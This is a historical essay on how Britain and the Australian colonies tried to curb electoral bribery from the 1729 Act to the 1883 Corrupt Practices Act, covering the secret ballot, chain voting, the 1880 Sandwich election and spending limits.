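Under the Act, a candidate or any two electors could demand on polling day that a voter swear he had received no reward or promise for his vote, and a false oath was perjury. ECPPEC cites the historian Frank O'Gorman's finding that officials administered the oath only three times in Liverpool between 1796 and 1830. A candidate who demanded it risked having his opponent demand it of the voters he had paid himself, and some rivals agreed in advance not to ask for it. Teed called for it repeatedly at Grampound in 1818, but at least 33 bribed men still voted.

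In a June 1809 debate reported in Hansard, the record of parliamentary proceedings, the MP Henry Thornton described how candidates got round the law by paying voters fourteen days after the election. A voter who had not yet been paid could swear that he had received no money. The oath also covered promises, so buyer and seller had to leave the promise unspoken. Open voting made the delay possible because the candidate could look up a man's vote before paying him.

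The 1729 Act also tried to get the parties to a bribe to inform on each other. An offender with no earlier conviction escaped all penalties if he exposed another offender within twelve months of the election and a court convicted that man. This looks like a serious threat to a man like Lopes, since any of his forty voters could have exposed him. Because anyone could sue for the £500 penalty, a voter who had sold his vote for £35 apparently stood to gain many times that sum by informing.

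The requirement of a conviction made the offer much less attractive. An informer whose case failed had admitted his own offence and could still face a £500 claim. If he stood to win or lose £500, he needed a better than even chance of a conviction to make informing worthwhile. He would also give up his bribe at the next election and anger neighbours who lived partly on their own bribes. In the Grampound case, a losing candidate gave the main evidence.

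In 1809 Parliament passed John Christian Curwen's bill prohibiting contracts for Commons seats, which patrons had been selling. MPs had weakened the bill by applying its penalties only to "express" agreements. One opponent, Abercromby, said that no man would be mad enough to put such an agreement in writing, and compared the rule to a murder law that required a witness to the killing. Another, Adam, pointed out that a court could fine a man for buying his seat without removing him from it. Thornton also disliked the word "express", but he supported the bill because implied bargains were already illegal. He thought it absurd to punish voters for selling votes while the sale of seats went unpunished.

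Some of the trade looked like ordinary dealing in land. A rich man who bought enough property that gave its owner influence at elections, such as burgage tenures, hardly needed to bribe anyone. Hansard records an objection in May 1809 that Curwen's first draft would stop the sale of all such property.

The Corrupt Practices Prevention Act of 1854 gathered the scattered law into one statute and defined bribery to include loans and offers as well as gifts. According to COVE, a website on Victorian history and literature, it also set small fines and made candidates submit itemised expenses to an auditor. Hansard records that in 1860 one MP dismissed this officer as "a mere machine for publishing the accounts". Such an auditor was unlikely to detect a bribe that a candidate left out of his accounts. The Act also punished only candidates for treating, as Parliament acknowledged in the opening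 section of the *Corrupt and Illegal Practices Prevention Act 1883*. A candidate's friends could therefore buy the drinks, much as Murena's friends had entertained Roman voters.

### Why so few bribers faced trial

Bribery laws could be enforced only if someone brought a case. In the 1809 debate, Adam complained that sometimes nobody could be found to petition, that petitions about bribery had to arrive within fourteen days of Parliament's meeting, and that evidence was hard to get. In March 1869 the Home Secretary, Henry Bruce, was still explaining the shortage of petitions, in a speech reported by Hansard. He said that penalties had accumulated, yet "little progress has been made in stopping" bribery.

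Bruce began with the expense of petitioning. A petitioner who lost usually had to pay the costs, even if he had good reason to complain. Until 1868 he also had to bring his witnesses to London and keep them there. *Tackling electoral corruption* (Rix 2018) quotes a contemporary description of these trips as "a sort of Saturnalia", with plenty to eat and drink at somebody else's expense. The hearing could not start until Parliament met, so witnesses had time to forget or to make a deal.

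Committees of MPs tried the petitions. *The Times* called these committees "the softest of tribunals", because each member remembered that the accused was "a member and a brother". A member who had spent heavily on his own election had another reason to be lenient.

Proving bribery might also unseat the winner without helping the loser, since the same electors could choose another opponent. If the evidence showed extensive corruption, Parliament might abolish the seat. Royal commissioners found that 64% of voters at Lancaster had taken part in corruption at the 1865 election, and Parliament disfranchised Lancaster, Great Yarmouth, Reigate and Totnes in 1867. The 36% of Lancaster voters whom the commissioners had not implicated also lost their borough vote. The threat of disfranchisement therefore gave honest voters a reason to keep quiet about their neighbours, and Bruce said that fear of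 it had prevented petitions in more than one case.

Often the losing candidate had bribed voters too. After one notorious borough election in the 1850s, nobody petitioned because each side knew that the other dared not. The buyer and seller of a vote already had reason to keep quiet, and in such places the buyer's rival did too, so bribery could go on openly with nobody in a position to complain.

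The 1865 election made bribery hard to ignore. Rix reports that candidates declared spending of £705,429, up from £403,852 in 1859, partly because there were more contests. Petitions unseated 16 MPs, up from 11, but that number is a poor measure of bribery because it depends on who chose to petition. At Totnes, some voters received offers of up to £200, which suggests that candidates did not fear the 1854 Act, then in its eleventh year.

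Benjamin Disraeli's government responded by trying to make detection more likely. Under the Election Petitions and Corrupt Practices at Elections Act of 1868, a judge tried each petition in the constituency. Supporters expected witnesses to be more honest in front of their neighbours, and trials to cost less. Disraeli had first proposed using two barristers, with a right of appeal to the Commons, but a select committee persuaded the government to leave petitions entirely to the courts. The judges objected, partly because they feared that partisan attacks on their decisions would damage their reputations.

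Within a year of the Act, MPs were disappointed. Robert Torrens, who had just survived a petition against his own election, told the Commons in the 1869 debate that trial by judges was a great gain because it marked bribery as disgraceful. But petitioners still lost interest once they had unseated their opponents, and there was no public prosecutor to pursue the people who had handed out the money. He also wanted judges to investigate the losing side. Bruce said that local trials remained expensive. Both men were judging the Act on its first few months, so their remarks are better evidence of its design than of its long-term effect.

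### Whether secrecy would do better

Radicals had asked for a secret ballot since the 1820s, and 216 MPs voted for it in 1839. George Grote, the historian who led the campaign in Parliament, wrote in 1831 that almost every elector thought of his vote as something to sell, and that only a secret ballot would change this. Richard Cobden, another radical, wanted it "to protect everybody in their votes from the influence of everybody else".

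Bruce, who had never voted for or against the ballot in his sixteen years as an MP, made a more cautious case for it. He expected the ballot to reduce bribery somewhat and probably to end intimidation, which he thought the greater evil. Bribery, he said, was confined to certain places, while in many counties one could guess how a whole village would vote by asking who owned it. Intimidation relied on open voting even more than bribery did. A briber had to pay for each vote he bought, but a landlord who threatened eviction paid nothing if his tenants obeyed, so he could threaten everyone on his estate as long as he could see how they voted.

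The most serious objection to the secret ballot came from John Stuart Mill, who sat in Parliament from 1865 to 1868 and agreed with the radicals on much else. He argued that voting was a public duty. Because most people had no vote, an elector voted on behalf of the whole community, which was entitled to know how he voted. In secret, a man could follow his private interest and never have to answer for it.

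Mill's argument that open voting held voters to account had some merit. In 1828 Irish Catholics, most of whom had no vote, put enough pressure on those who did to get Daniel O'Connell elected. But open voting also let a man's landlord, his employer and the agent with the bribe money see how he had voted, and they had far more power than his neighbours to reward or ruin him. Bruce had watched workmen tell small shopkeepers that they would lose their custom unless they supported a particular candidate. He regarded this as intimidation, although the workmen were holding the shopkeepers to account as Mill wanted.

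In July 1868 Mill tried to extend the election petitions bill to municipal elections, calling municipal bribery "the great school of Parliamentary bribery", as Hansard reports. He wanted votes to stay open and the law to punish bribery more effectively. Parliament had been passing laws against bribery under open voting since 1696 with little success, but Mill could fairly reply that no judge had yet tried an election petition.

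According to History Today, the staunchest supporters of open voting were the landed elite, who wanted to keep what they called their "legitimate influence" over tenants. Some radicals also disliked secrecy. The Chartist leader Feargus O'Connor said that it "put a mask on an honest face", and he had the demand for a secret ballot removed from the movement's petition in 1848.

Bruce shared some of this unease, since a secret ballot would let a voter lie about how he had voted. But being able to lie would also protect the voter, so Bruce wanted secrecy to be compulsory. If electors could choose to vote openly, he said, a briber would tell them, "I cannot pay you unless you vote openly".

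A parliamentary inquiry gave secret voting lukewarm support. Gladstone's Liberal government then passed the Ballot Act in 1872, sixteen years after the colony of Victoria adopted a secret ballot.

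## The ballot devised in the Australian colonies, 1856

Three Australian colonies made voting secret in 1856. Tasmania's law dates from 7 February, Victoria's from 19 March and South Australia's from 2 April. Older handbooks date the Tasmanian ballot to 1858, as does the American lawyer Wigmore in his 1889 survey, *The Australian Ballot System as Embodied in the Legislation of Various Countries*. Newman (2003), in *Tasmania and the Secret Ballot*, argues for 1856, partly from a rare copy of the colony's Electoral Act of that year. The design that reformers abroad called the Australian ballot took shape in the better-known Victorian debates.

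### Nicholson, Chapman and Boothby

People in Victoria had voted openly since 1843, by a slightly different method from the English. According to Hirst's *Making Voting Secret*, a voter wrote his candidate's name and his own on any piece of paper and took it to the returning officer, the official in charge of the election, who read the choice aloud. Polls often took place in pubs, where each candidate had a room with free drink and papers ready for signing. Clerks posted the totals every hour. In a close race, some voters waited until late afternoon and then voted for whoever offered the most drink.

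Landlords and employers had less power over voters than in England because work was easier to find, though they still had some. One Melbourne landlord gave a shopkeeper a week's notice for voting against his candidate in a city council election. But two popular politicians, John O'Shanassy and John Fawkner, thought the colony could safely keep open voting even if England could not.

William Nicholson, a grocer who had become mayor of Melbourne, opposed the secret ballot when he stood for the colony's Legislative Council in 1851. By December 1855 he had changed his mind and moved that any new electoral law should provide for it. He warned that ministers could dismiss workers who voted against their wishes, because the government now owned the railways and ran the police. He also expected treating to stop, because candidates would not pay for drink if they could not check how the drinkers voted.

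William Stawell, the attorney-general, called secret voting "un-English and unconstitutional", according to the National Museum of Australia's *Secret ballot introduced*. He predicted that electors would drink a candidate's grog, wear his colours and vote against him. Nicholson and Stawell both thought that secret voting would make a voter's promise unenforceable. Nicholson expected candidates to stop paying as a result, but Stawell expected them to keep paying and voters to learn to lie, much as Cicero had complained at Rome.

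John Goodman, a squatter (a large-scale grazier), gave conservatives a reason to support the ballot. Rising rents had given most Melbourne householders the vote, and a new £1 mining licence had given it to the gold diggers. Goodman thought the cautious voter now needed protection from his workmates and neighbours, and called the ballot the "only means of conservatism left to the colony". The motion passed by 33 votes to 25, with conservatives and radicals on both sides.

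The ministry resigned the next day. Nicholson could not form another, so the same ministers came back. They agreed to let the Council adopt the ballot but refused to help draft it, and Stawell said its supporters would make such a mess of the details that they would have to give up. He had some grounds for this. Nicholson wanted voters to fill in cards in a private room, with a different colour for each candidate to help men who could not read, but anyone who saw such a card would have known the vote.

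Nicholson turned to Henry Chapman, a lawyer who had reached Melbourne in 1854. The Parliament of Australia's *Inventing the Nation Through the Ballot Box* describes Chapman as a friend of John Stuart Mill who had seen employers intimidate their workers at Canadian elections in 1834. Chapman proposed that the government print voting papers listing all the candidates. Nicholson's side presented the plan on 23 January 1856, and the bill passed on 13 March by a single vote, according to WordDisk's *Electoral Act 1856*.

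South Australians first planned to have each voter bring a closed white paper with a name written inside. Hirst finds that they dropped this on 22 February for Chapman's plan. The Centre of Democracy's *South Australia introduced the secret ballot* credits William Boothby, who ran the colony's elections, with a version that used the Victorian paper but left off the voter's number. Wigmore instead credits two politicians, Francis Dutton and Richard Hanson, and says they consulted no other system. He relied on Dutton's testimony and a law of 1857–8, so he missed the borrowing of 1856. Boothby's strongest claim to credit is therefore for leaving off the voter's number.

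Robert Torrens, who later complained to the House of Commons about the English petition trials, opposed the ballot in South Australia because Mill's arguments had persuaded him. Wigmore reports that the ballot's results completely converted him.

### Papers that showed the vote

Written ballots were already common in Europe and America, but voters or parties supplied them, and the paper often showed how someone had voted. *Ballot Papers and the Practice of Elections* (Crook and Crook, 2015) collects examples from three countries. In the London parish of St George in 1834, the two sides used blue and green lists, and an observer said he could tell who had won from the colours going in. From 1835, English borough voters had to sign their papers, which any burgess could inspect for a shilling during the next six months, so a briber could check how someone had voted.

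Legislators tried to make ballots look alike. Maine banned coloured ballots in 1831, and France did in 1848. Parties then used different shades of white, thicknesses of paper and typefaces. In the Haute-Garonne in 1869, one French candidate copied the look of his opponent's ballot to protect his own supporters, and the opponent printed a new one on the eve of the poll. Colour bans could not work while each party printed its own ballots and wanted to recognise them.

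A voter could write his own paper at home and fold it, but to keep it secret he had to resist everyone who wanted to see it. In a French village in 1848, a tax official talked a voter into showing his paper and changed a name on it. The priest then came back, tore it up and had the man take another. Brent (2019) writes in *The secret ballot with an antipodean twist* that "secrecy was optional", which helped anyone who was buying votes.

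### How the new paper removed the proof

Under the Victorian Act, as printed by Founding Docs, an archive of Australian constitutional documents, the returning officer had the ballot papers printed after nominations closed and kept them in his custody. Party agents could still stand outside, but they could no longer hand a man a completed ballot and follow him to the box.

All the ballot papers in a district were alike and named every candidate. The voter struck out the names he did not want. A vote for Bailey therefore differed from a vote for Sladen only in the pen strokes, so nobody could tell them apart by the colour or thickness of the paper.

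A voter received his paper inside the polling place after the officer found his name on the roll. Taking it out of the room, marked or unmarked, was an offence. A buyer therefore could not mark the paper beforehand or inspect it afterwards.

The private compartment kept watchers from seeing a voter's pen strokes. Nicholson's draft provided for one room with one desk, and Stawell calculated that at three minutes a voter, only 200 people could vote in a ten-hour day. Charles Griffith, who had voted against the ballot, asked why a polling booth should not have five or six compartments. Carpenters built them as stalls four feet wide and eight feet high. The partitions mattered because the Act let the candidates' scrutineers, or observers, stay in the ballot room.

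The law also let an officer mark the paper for a man who could not read. A bribed voter could pretend to be illiterate and name his choice within a scrutineer's hearing, which would have again given the buyer proof of how he voted.

The returning officer signed the back of each paper as the official mark. The voter folded the paper in a way that hid the names and left the signature visible, then dropped it into the box in front of the officer and scrutineers. This made it hard to substitute a party's imitation ballot, which might have carried a secret sign.

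A voter who sold his vote could still mark his paper, perhaps with a small star, and the buyer's scrutineer could look for it at the count. The Victorian Act invalidated papers on which too many names had not been struck out, but its voting rules did not mention private marks. Since 1798, France had voided papers from which officials could identify the voter. From 1858, South Australians marked a cross in a printed box instead of striking out names, which left slightly less room for private marks.

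The combination of names a voter left standing could help identify his ballot to a buyer, even if he added no mark. At Geelong in September 1856, seven candidates stood for four seats, and a voter could leave up to four names standing. A buyer who wanted one candidate could tell each seller which of the other six to leave as well. There are 42 ways to leave from none to three of them, so he could in principle give 42 men a different pattern each. Many honest voters would have produced the same patterns by chance, so a pattern was much weaker proof than a star.

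The Act also kept the ballot box shut until the poll closed. Nobody knew the hourly totals, so a voter could no longer tell when the race was close enough for him to ask more for his vote. The Act kept the old English oath as a declaration that the voter had not received or been promised any reward, and lying carried the penalties of perjury.

The first elections under the Act, held between August and October 1856, were so quiet that some voters missed the old festivity. Hirst finds that candidates still collected promises of support and that the men who promised still expected a drink. Wigmore, citing Nicholson among others, reports that personal canvassing almost disappeared. But Nicholson was defending his own reform, so Hirst's less flattering account is safer to rely on. It suggests that treating could survive the secret ballot, since most voters seem to have kept their word even when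 nobody could check.

### The number on the paper

Stawell's most damaging objection was that once an impostor's paper was in the box, nobody could tell it from the others, so a court could not remove the false vote. Goodman asked Americans in the colony how they handled this problem, and one described a system in which officials wrote the voter's number from the electoral roll on his paper. The Council copied this system, which let investigators exclude both papers if two carried the same number.

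Every Victorian ballot paper was numbered and could be traced to the voter. Officials sealed the papers after the election, and the clerk of the Council or Assembly kept them for two years. During that time, a court or parliamentary committee could use a paper as proof of how somebody had voted.

Hirst sees no threat to secrecy in this, because the people counting the votes would not know the voters' numbers. But the Act allowed anyone to buy a copy of the roll for two shillings, and the scrutineers had lists at the polling table. An observer who saw both sides of a paper could have looked up the voter's name. Officers and scrutineers had to declare that they would not help to discover anyone's vote, but this was a weaker safeguard than a blank back, since a rich enough buyer might bribe an officer to break his promise.

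There is little sign that anyone used the numbers on ballot papers to trace votes in 1856. But some voters were suspicious of the numbers, and a vote buyer could have exploited that suspicion without tracing any votes. Victoria stopped numbering ballot papers in 1938. South Australia never numbered its papers, and accepted that its courts therefore could not identify votes cast by impostors.

### Chain voting

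Unnumbered papers allowed a different trick, which Crook and Crook call the "Tasmanian dodge" and Americans later named chain voting. The first bribed voter collects an official paper, hides it, drops a dummy into the box and brings the blank out to the buyer. The buyer marks the blank and gives it to the second voter, who casts it and brings out his own blank. The buyer pays him and marks the new paper for a third voter.

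The buyer never sees anyone vote, but each fresh blank shows that the man who brought it did not use it. In the bribery model, *q* returns nearly to 1. One stolen paper can serve for the whole day, and the private compartment hides the switch. A seller who changes his mind can still spoil the marked paper by adding a second cross where only one is allowed. The buyer then loses a vote, but the seller's own candidate does not gain one.

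An official signature or initials make the first step harder, because the dummy must carry a forgery, but they don't prevent the later steps, in which every paper is genuine. Numbering the papers works better. If the officer gave paper 12 to one man and the next man tries to cast it, its number won't match that of the paper he was given. But somebody has to check the number before the paper goes into the box. Otherwise, a later search will find only one dummy and one missing number, because the next man in turn cast each of the other stolen papers.

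The counterfoil is a neater way to make the same check. The officer tears each numbered paper from a book and keeps a matching slip, as British officers have done since 1872. If the number is on a stub that the officer removes after checking it, he can stop the chain without leaving anything on the ballot that identifies the voter. Pennsylvania and Ohio adopted stubs and counterfoils only in 1931.

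### Was secrecy the invention?

Founding Docs' *Electoral Act 1856 (Vic)* calls Victoria's legislature the first in the world to adopt the secret ballot. Tasmania's date casts doubt on that, and Rome had used written ballots two thousand years earlier. France's constitution of 1795 also promised a "secret vote", although Crook and Crook point out that the French kept voting in public assemblies.

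Peter Brent, an Australian writer on elections, argued in *The Australian ballot* (2006) that historians had confused the secret ballot with the government-printed ballot paper. Ballots that counted as secret were already in use in Europe and America, and Australians added the government-printed paper, which he called wholly original and more important. Hirst agrees that the new method was the innovation. He adds that Chapman's idea solved a problem of fraud, since anyone could slip in extra papers if voters brought their own unsigned ones.

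Crook and Crook weaken the claim that the Australian ballot was original. English poor law authorities were printing official voting papers from 1834, though voters had to initial their choices. In early modern Kingston-upon-Thames, each of the fifteen electors went alone into a room and struck out a name with a pen on a single paper listing the candidates. In 1794 a French lawyer, Jacques-Vincent Delacroix, proposed printed papers for referendums, which voters would mark unseen in compartments, fold and put in a closed box. Brent conceded in 2019 that the idea might not be Australian.

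Combining official ballots with secrecy does more to stop bribery than either does alone. Ballots printed by parties could be recognizable even when the law made the vote secret, and an official paper that the voter had to initial was proof of how he voted. The Australian colonies were the first to use a full set of these safeguards in parliamentary elections. Crook and Crook say that Chapman already knew French and American practices when he reached Victoria, but this does not show that he had heard of Delacroix.

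## Britain after the Ballot Act, 1872 to 1911

From July 1872 a British voter marked a cross on an official paper, folded it and dropped it into a closed box. The Ballot Act required him to mark it "secretly", as Irish Legal News notes in *Irish Legal Heritage*. Each paper had a number on its back. The officer who issued it kept a counterfoil with the same number and wrote the voter's electoral register number on the counterfoil, so a court could later find out how he had voted. The House of Lords had insisted on the numbering to protect elections against impostors. William Forster, the minister in charge of the bill, accepted it on conditions that he explained in a debate reported by Hansard. Nobody could trace a vote until it had proved invalid, and the numbers had to stay hidden during the count, so a briber could not easily use them.

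### Why secrecy could not be optional

The Lords also removed the secrecy requirement, so a voter could mark his paper privately or show it to anyone. Forster told the Commons that any voter could then "be bribed or bullied into voting openly", and that he would rather wait another year than accept the change. Edward Leatham, a Liberal MP who had introduced his own ballot bill, said that the original bill kept a briber from knowing whether he had "value for his bribe". Under the Lords' version, the briber could check the vote as easily as before.

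Hansard records that the Marquess of Ripon made the same case in the Lords in July. Like Henry Bruce in 1869, he expected bribers to demand an open vote, and he thought that voters who sold their votes in groups would be the first to comply. Ripon added that people who would hesitate to tell a man how to vote would feel less guilty about telling him to vote in the open, and that an organisation could spend an election or two demanding only that. Once open voting was normal again, he argued, intimidation would be as easy as ever.

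The Duke of Northumberland, a Conservative, voted with the government because he thought optional secrecy would lead to mob coercion, according to *News of the Week*, a column in the weekly magazine The Spectator. Hansard records the argument that a workman's fellows would suspect him if he voted secretly, and would question and torment him until they found out how he had voted.

Earl Russell, a former prime minister who opposed the whole bill, unintentionally supplied some evidence for this. He said that Massachusetts had once let voters ask at a public office for an envelope to hide their votes, but that very few did and the state repealed the law. Russell concluded that voters did not want secrecy. But asking for an envelope showed that a man had something to hide, so the story fits Ripon's fear just as well.

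Benjamin Disraeli, who led the Conservatives, replied that the government's own bill already had an open ballot for some people, since a voter who could not read had to tell an official his choice. Disraeli put such voters at one in five, the share of bridegrooms who could not sign their names. He said they were the people most exposed to bribes and threats. Gladstone answered that plenty of men married without having a vote, and guessed the true figure was nearer one in twenty. The bill also required strong proof of illiteracy. Another Conservative, Michael Hicks-Beach, predicted that corrupt constituencies would turn out to have an extraordinary number of illiterates.

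Hicks-Beach made a better objection, that the bill set no penalty for a voter who displayed his paper. Leatham had proposed one, and Gladstone had supported him, arguing that a man under pressure could refuse more easily if showing his vote was a crime. The Commons rejected the proposal by 28 votes. Forster's legal adviser thought that displaying a vote would technically be an offence but that a prosecution would probably fail. Instead, the bill set a penalty of up to six months in prison for any officer, clerk or candidate's agent at a polling station who revealed how someone had voted. An agent who saw a bribed man's cross therefore committed a crime if he reported it to the briber, but this was a weak protection because neither of them had any reason to confess.

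Gladstone conceded that nothing could stop a man from telling anyone how he had voted. He insisted only that secrecy be compulsory while voting, so that "within the polling-booth there should be no option at all". A voter who talks afterwards may be lying, so a briber has little reason to believe him.

The Lords voted 157 to 138 to give up optional secrecy, but they kept a clause under which the Act would lapse at the end of 1880 unless Parliament renewed it. Renewal therefore came up while investigators were collecting evidence on the most notorious election in decades.

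### Threats and bribes

The ballot soon weakened the influence of employers and landlords over voters. After the Conservatives won an early by-election under the Act, Lord Salisbury noted that the ballot had "covered a large number of Liberal desertions". According to PoliticsHome's *Secrets of the ballot box* (2022), he meant that working men could now defy Liberal employers without fear of the sack. At the general election of 1874, voters in many Irish constituencies ignored the landowners who had previously guided them, and Ireland elected 58 MPs committed to Home Rule, or self-government. Home Rule had its own appeal, so the ballot doesn't fully explain this result, but Bruce had expected it.

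*Recipes for Corruption*, published in The Spectator in 1875, argued that the secret ballot was less effective against bribery than against intimidation. A landlord threatens a tenant only if he expects the tenant to vote the other way. Such a tenant has political convictions and therefore a reason to break his promise, and under the ballot "a lie will keep him safe from harm". A man who sells his vote to the highest bidder has no convictions and gains nothing by deceiving the buyer, so a little natural good feeling is enough to make him keep his word. The writer thought that election agents had already worked this out.

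In the simple bribery model, the corrupt elector described in The Spectator has a *c* (his dislike of voting the buyer's way) of about zero, so even a tiny *g* (his discomfort at breaking a promise) is enough to make him keep the bargain. The writer supposed that such a man would usually not vote if he could not sell his vote. On that view, the briber was mostly paying him to turn out, and the secret ballot did not hide whether he had voted.

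The argument makes two weak assumptions, that people with convictions never take bribes and that only one side is paying. If both sides pay, a man with no convictions owes both the same gratitude.

The writer also considered a rule that would void an election if a candidate made any payment outside official channels. Under that rule, agents would pay bribes in their opponents' names to get the opponents' victories overturned. The writer ended by recommending prison for those who gave or took bribes, hoping that people would eventually see bribery as a serious crime.

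### The election of 1880

The 1880 general election showed that the secret ballot had not ended bribery. Rix, in *Tackling the problem of electoral corruption*, reports that petitions unseated 18 MPs for corruption, and four more lost their seats after by-elections that year. The government appointed eight royal commissions, the most ever, to investigate the worst places. They named 9,000 people guilty of corrupt practices, including magistrates and mayors. In Gloucester they named well over a third of the electors, and one councillor had personally handed out £1,382. Both parties were involved, and the Liberals lost 14 of the 22 seats.

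The borough of Sandwich in Kent, which included the towns of Deal and Walmer, had about 2,000 electors when it voted in May 1880, a few weeks after the general election. The Spectator's *The Borough of Sandwich*, which summarised the commissioners' report in February 1881, puts the number of people who took bribes at 1,005, so half the electorate may have sold its votes. The commissioners recorded that 127 of the bribe-takers took money from both parties.

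Charles Crompton Roberts, the Conservative candidate, arrived expecting to spend about £10,000, or £5 for every elector. His agent's clerk received £2,500 and spent nearly all of it on bribes of £3 each. The organisers drew up a list of 850 names, divided it into groups and sent out about 40 people with the money. The Liberals spent about £1,400 in the same way.

Both sides also paid for rooms and work that nobody needed. The Conservatives rented rooms in 89 of the 142 public houses and the Liberals in 34. One publican rented the inside of his house to one party and the outside to the other for posters. The parties paid women to sew flags, men to put up flagpoles, and other men, most of them voters, to guard the poles. One man received six years' rent for the patch of garden in which a pole stood. The Spectator reported that two judges had declared the election void because of the rented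 public houses, and had found the losing side's agents guilty of corrupt practices too.

The commissioners questioned some of the men who had been paid twice. *The Advantage of the Ballot*, an article in New Zealand's Daily Telegraph (Napier), reprinted part of the evidence. A shoemaker took money from both sides and voted Conservative because he did not like the Liberals' ways. A labourer from Deal did the same because his family had always voted Conservative. A third man got £5 on the morning of the election, later found £3 under a dish on his table, and voted Liberal as usual. These men had convictions, contrary to what The Spectator had supposed five years earlier. The ballot let them be paid for votes they had always meant to cast.

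PoliticsHome quotes parliamentary commissioners who reported in 1880 that the ballot had not had "the slightest effect in checking bribery", and that it had enabled many voters to take bribes from both sides. Their one reason for hope was that a briber could no longer be sure his money was not wasted. The first claim is too strong if it means that the ballot changed nothing, because a buyer who pays 127 men for votes that his rival has also bought gets much less for his money. But voters at Liverpool had already taken one candidate's money and voted for the other in 1830, when votes were still cast aloud.

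The risk of wasting money did not deter candidates either. At Oxford, in another contest soon after the general election, the Conservatives spent about £8,000 to poll 2,725 votes, nearly £3 a vote. The Spectator's *The Extent of Bribery* estimated that considerably more than a third of voters there had taken bribes.

### From votes to turnout

Candidates may have gone on paying after 1872 but for something different. Kam (2016), in *The Secret Ballot and the Market for Votes at 19th-Century British Elections*, tested this idea by modelling an exchange between one candidate and one voter. He used the model to predict how the ballot would change the price of a bribe, the effect of campaign spending on a candidate's chances, and turnout. He compared these predictions with bribe prices and campaign spending at more than 500 parliamentary elections.

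An example with invented prices shows why those three quantities are worth measuring. Suppose an opponent wants £10 to change sides, and some supporters want £3 each to give up half a day's work and vote. Under open voting, a candidate may well pay them all. Under the secret ballot, the candidate cannot check how the opponent voted, but an agent can still see whether the supporters turn up. If the candidate then pays only the supporters, the average bribe falls.

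Extra money also gains the candidate fewer votes. Paying an opponent to switch improved his margin by two votes, at £5 a vote. Without that option, he must turn to supporters who want £6 or £7 to vote. Turnout rises if he pays supporters to vote, but it may fall if he pays opponents to stay at home.

Kam's results were consistent with the argument that the ballot led candidates to move their money from buying votes to buying turnout. If so, the ballot's supporters and the commissioners could both be right, since bribery could stay common while becoming less able to change minds. The evidence is hard to collect, however, because bribe prices from this period come largely from election petitions, and therefore from places where somebody complained. Parliament had also given the vote to many poorer men in 1867, and they may have sold their votes for less regardless of the voting method. Aidt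 and Jensen (2017), in *From Open to Secret Ballot*, argue that growing incomes, cities and schooling were undermining the market for votes anyway.

Some of the Sandwich evidence fits Kam's account. Crompton Roberts canvassed many electors himself and kept notes for his agent, including "Very favourable and poor" and "Promised; wants a little drop". These men already leaned his way, and paying them made sure they voted.

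His side also tried to win over opponents. The argument Conservatives pressed hardest on voters was that the party would not contest the borough again unless it won. The town lived partly on election spending, so this was a threat to take that money away. The Spectator thought it led many Liberals to vote Conservative in that election. Like the Roman promises to a whole century, the threat depended on the published result, so the party did not need to see anybody's ballot.

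### The Act of 1883

Sir Henry James, the attorney general, first introduced a bill against corrupt election practices in January 1881. It took three sessions and 23 nights in committee, and became law as the Corrupt and Illegal Practices Prevention Act in August 1883. In a handbook published that year, *The Corrupt Practices Act, 1883*, J. Renwick Seager gave the Act's two aims as preventing corrupt practices and making elections cheaper.

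The Act introduced a limit on each candidate's spending, which depended on the type and size of the constituency. At York, which had 11,387 voters, the limit was £650. A candidate who spent all of it on £3 bribes could have paid 216 people, under 2% of the electorate. He could leave the bribes out of his accounts, but the Act also made a false declaration an illegal practice.

The Act also limited the number of paid workers and committee rooms, and banned committee rooms in public houses. Rix quotes a description of candidates in 1880 employing "crowds of clerks who wrote nothing" and messengers who only carried messages between public houses. Until 1883 a court had to decide whether such a man had been paid for his services or for his vote. Under the Act, it only had to check whether the candidate had employed more workers than the limit allowed.

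Candidates could no longer pay for voters' transport to the poll. They had spent £273,000 on it in 1880, nearly a sixth of all declared spending. Much of that money had presumably gone on getting supporters to vote, so the ban covered turnout buying as well as disguised bribes. Some MPs worried that it would keep old people and men voting in their dinner hour from getting to the poll.

The 1883 Act also raised the penalties. James had wanted two years' hard labour or a £500 fine for treating, but he settled for one year or £200 because MPs feared a very harsh law would create sympathy for the people it punished. According to UK Parliament's *Corrupt and Illegal Practices Act, 1883*, a corrupt candidate could not stand anywhere for seven years and could never stand in the same constituency again. A rich man could easily pay £200, but no payment could spare him disqualification, which denied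 him the seat he had bribed voters to win.

MPs had their own reasons to support the spending limits. Declared spending had reached £1,737,300 in 1880, about £750,000 more than in 1874, and the true figure was probably between £2 million and £3 million. A candidate who refused to pay risked losing to one who paid. Roman candidates had faced the same problem and only occasionally agreed among themselves to stop. The 1883 Act set limits for British candidates that a court could enforce, and gave them a polite way to refuse their own supporters.

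### How much of the change was due to the Act

Spending fell sharply and stayed down. Rix, in *A ‘revolution’ in electioneering?*, gives the candidates' declared totals and the average cost of each vote polled, in shillings and pence (there were 12 pence in a shilling and 20 shillings in a pound):

| General election | Declared spending | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1880 | £1,737,300 | 18s. 9d. |
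| 1885 | £1,026,646 | 4s. 5d. |
| 1892 | £958,532 | 4s. 1d. |
| 1900 | £777,429 | 4s. 4d. |
| 1906 | £1,166,859 | 4s. 1¼d. |
| December 1910 | £978,312 | 3s. 8d. |

The number of MPs who lost their seats also fell. Petitions unseated 18 after the general election of 1880, four after that of 1885, and never more than five after any later one. In total, 25 MPs lost their seats for corrupt or illegal practices between 1885 and 1911.

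Rix thinks that the reforms of 1884 and 1885, as well as the Act, contributed to the decline of corruption. The reforms raised the electorate from 3,152,000 to 5,708,000 and redrew the seats, most of which now elected one member. They also removed many small boroughs, where a few hundred bribes could decide an election.

The increase in votes certainly accounts for part of the fall in cost per vote. Total spending dropped by about 41% between 1880 and 1885, while the figures imply that the number of votes rose to about two and a half times its 1880 level. If no more people had voted in 1885 than in 1880, the same spending would have come to about 11 shillings a vote. But without a spending limit, candidates would probably have spent more as the electorate grew, so this calculation may understate the limit's effect.

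York offers a better test because it held a by-election under the new rules in November 1883, before the other reforms. Rix's *The impact of the 1883 Corrupt Practices Act* draws on an account by York's Liberal agent, E. T. Wilkinson. Total spending fell from £10,500 for three candidates in 1880 to £1,100 for two, or from an average of £3,500 each to £550. Spending on clerks and messengers fell from £2,319 to £178, and 40 of them were enough to do the work. York's cab owners, who had lost their election trade, jeered at the Liberals' supporters.

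This was a single contest, and agents from elsewhere came to watch, which may have encouraged good behaviour. Even so, Wilkinson saw "considerable" bribery. The bribers promised to pay after the election, as their predecessors had done to get round the bribery oath. They could no longer look up each man's vote before paying him, but they could still wait to see whether their candidate had won. The Conservative, Sir Frederick Milner, beat Wilkinson's side by 21 votes. Wilkinson therefore had some reason to stress the corruption, but he praised the Act warmly and thought bribery less open and widespread than before.

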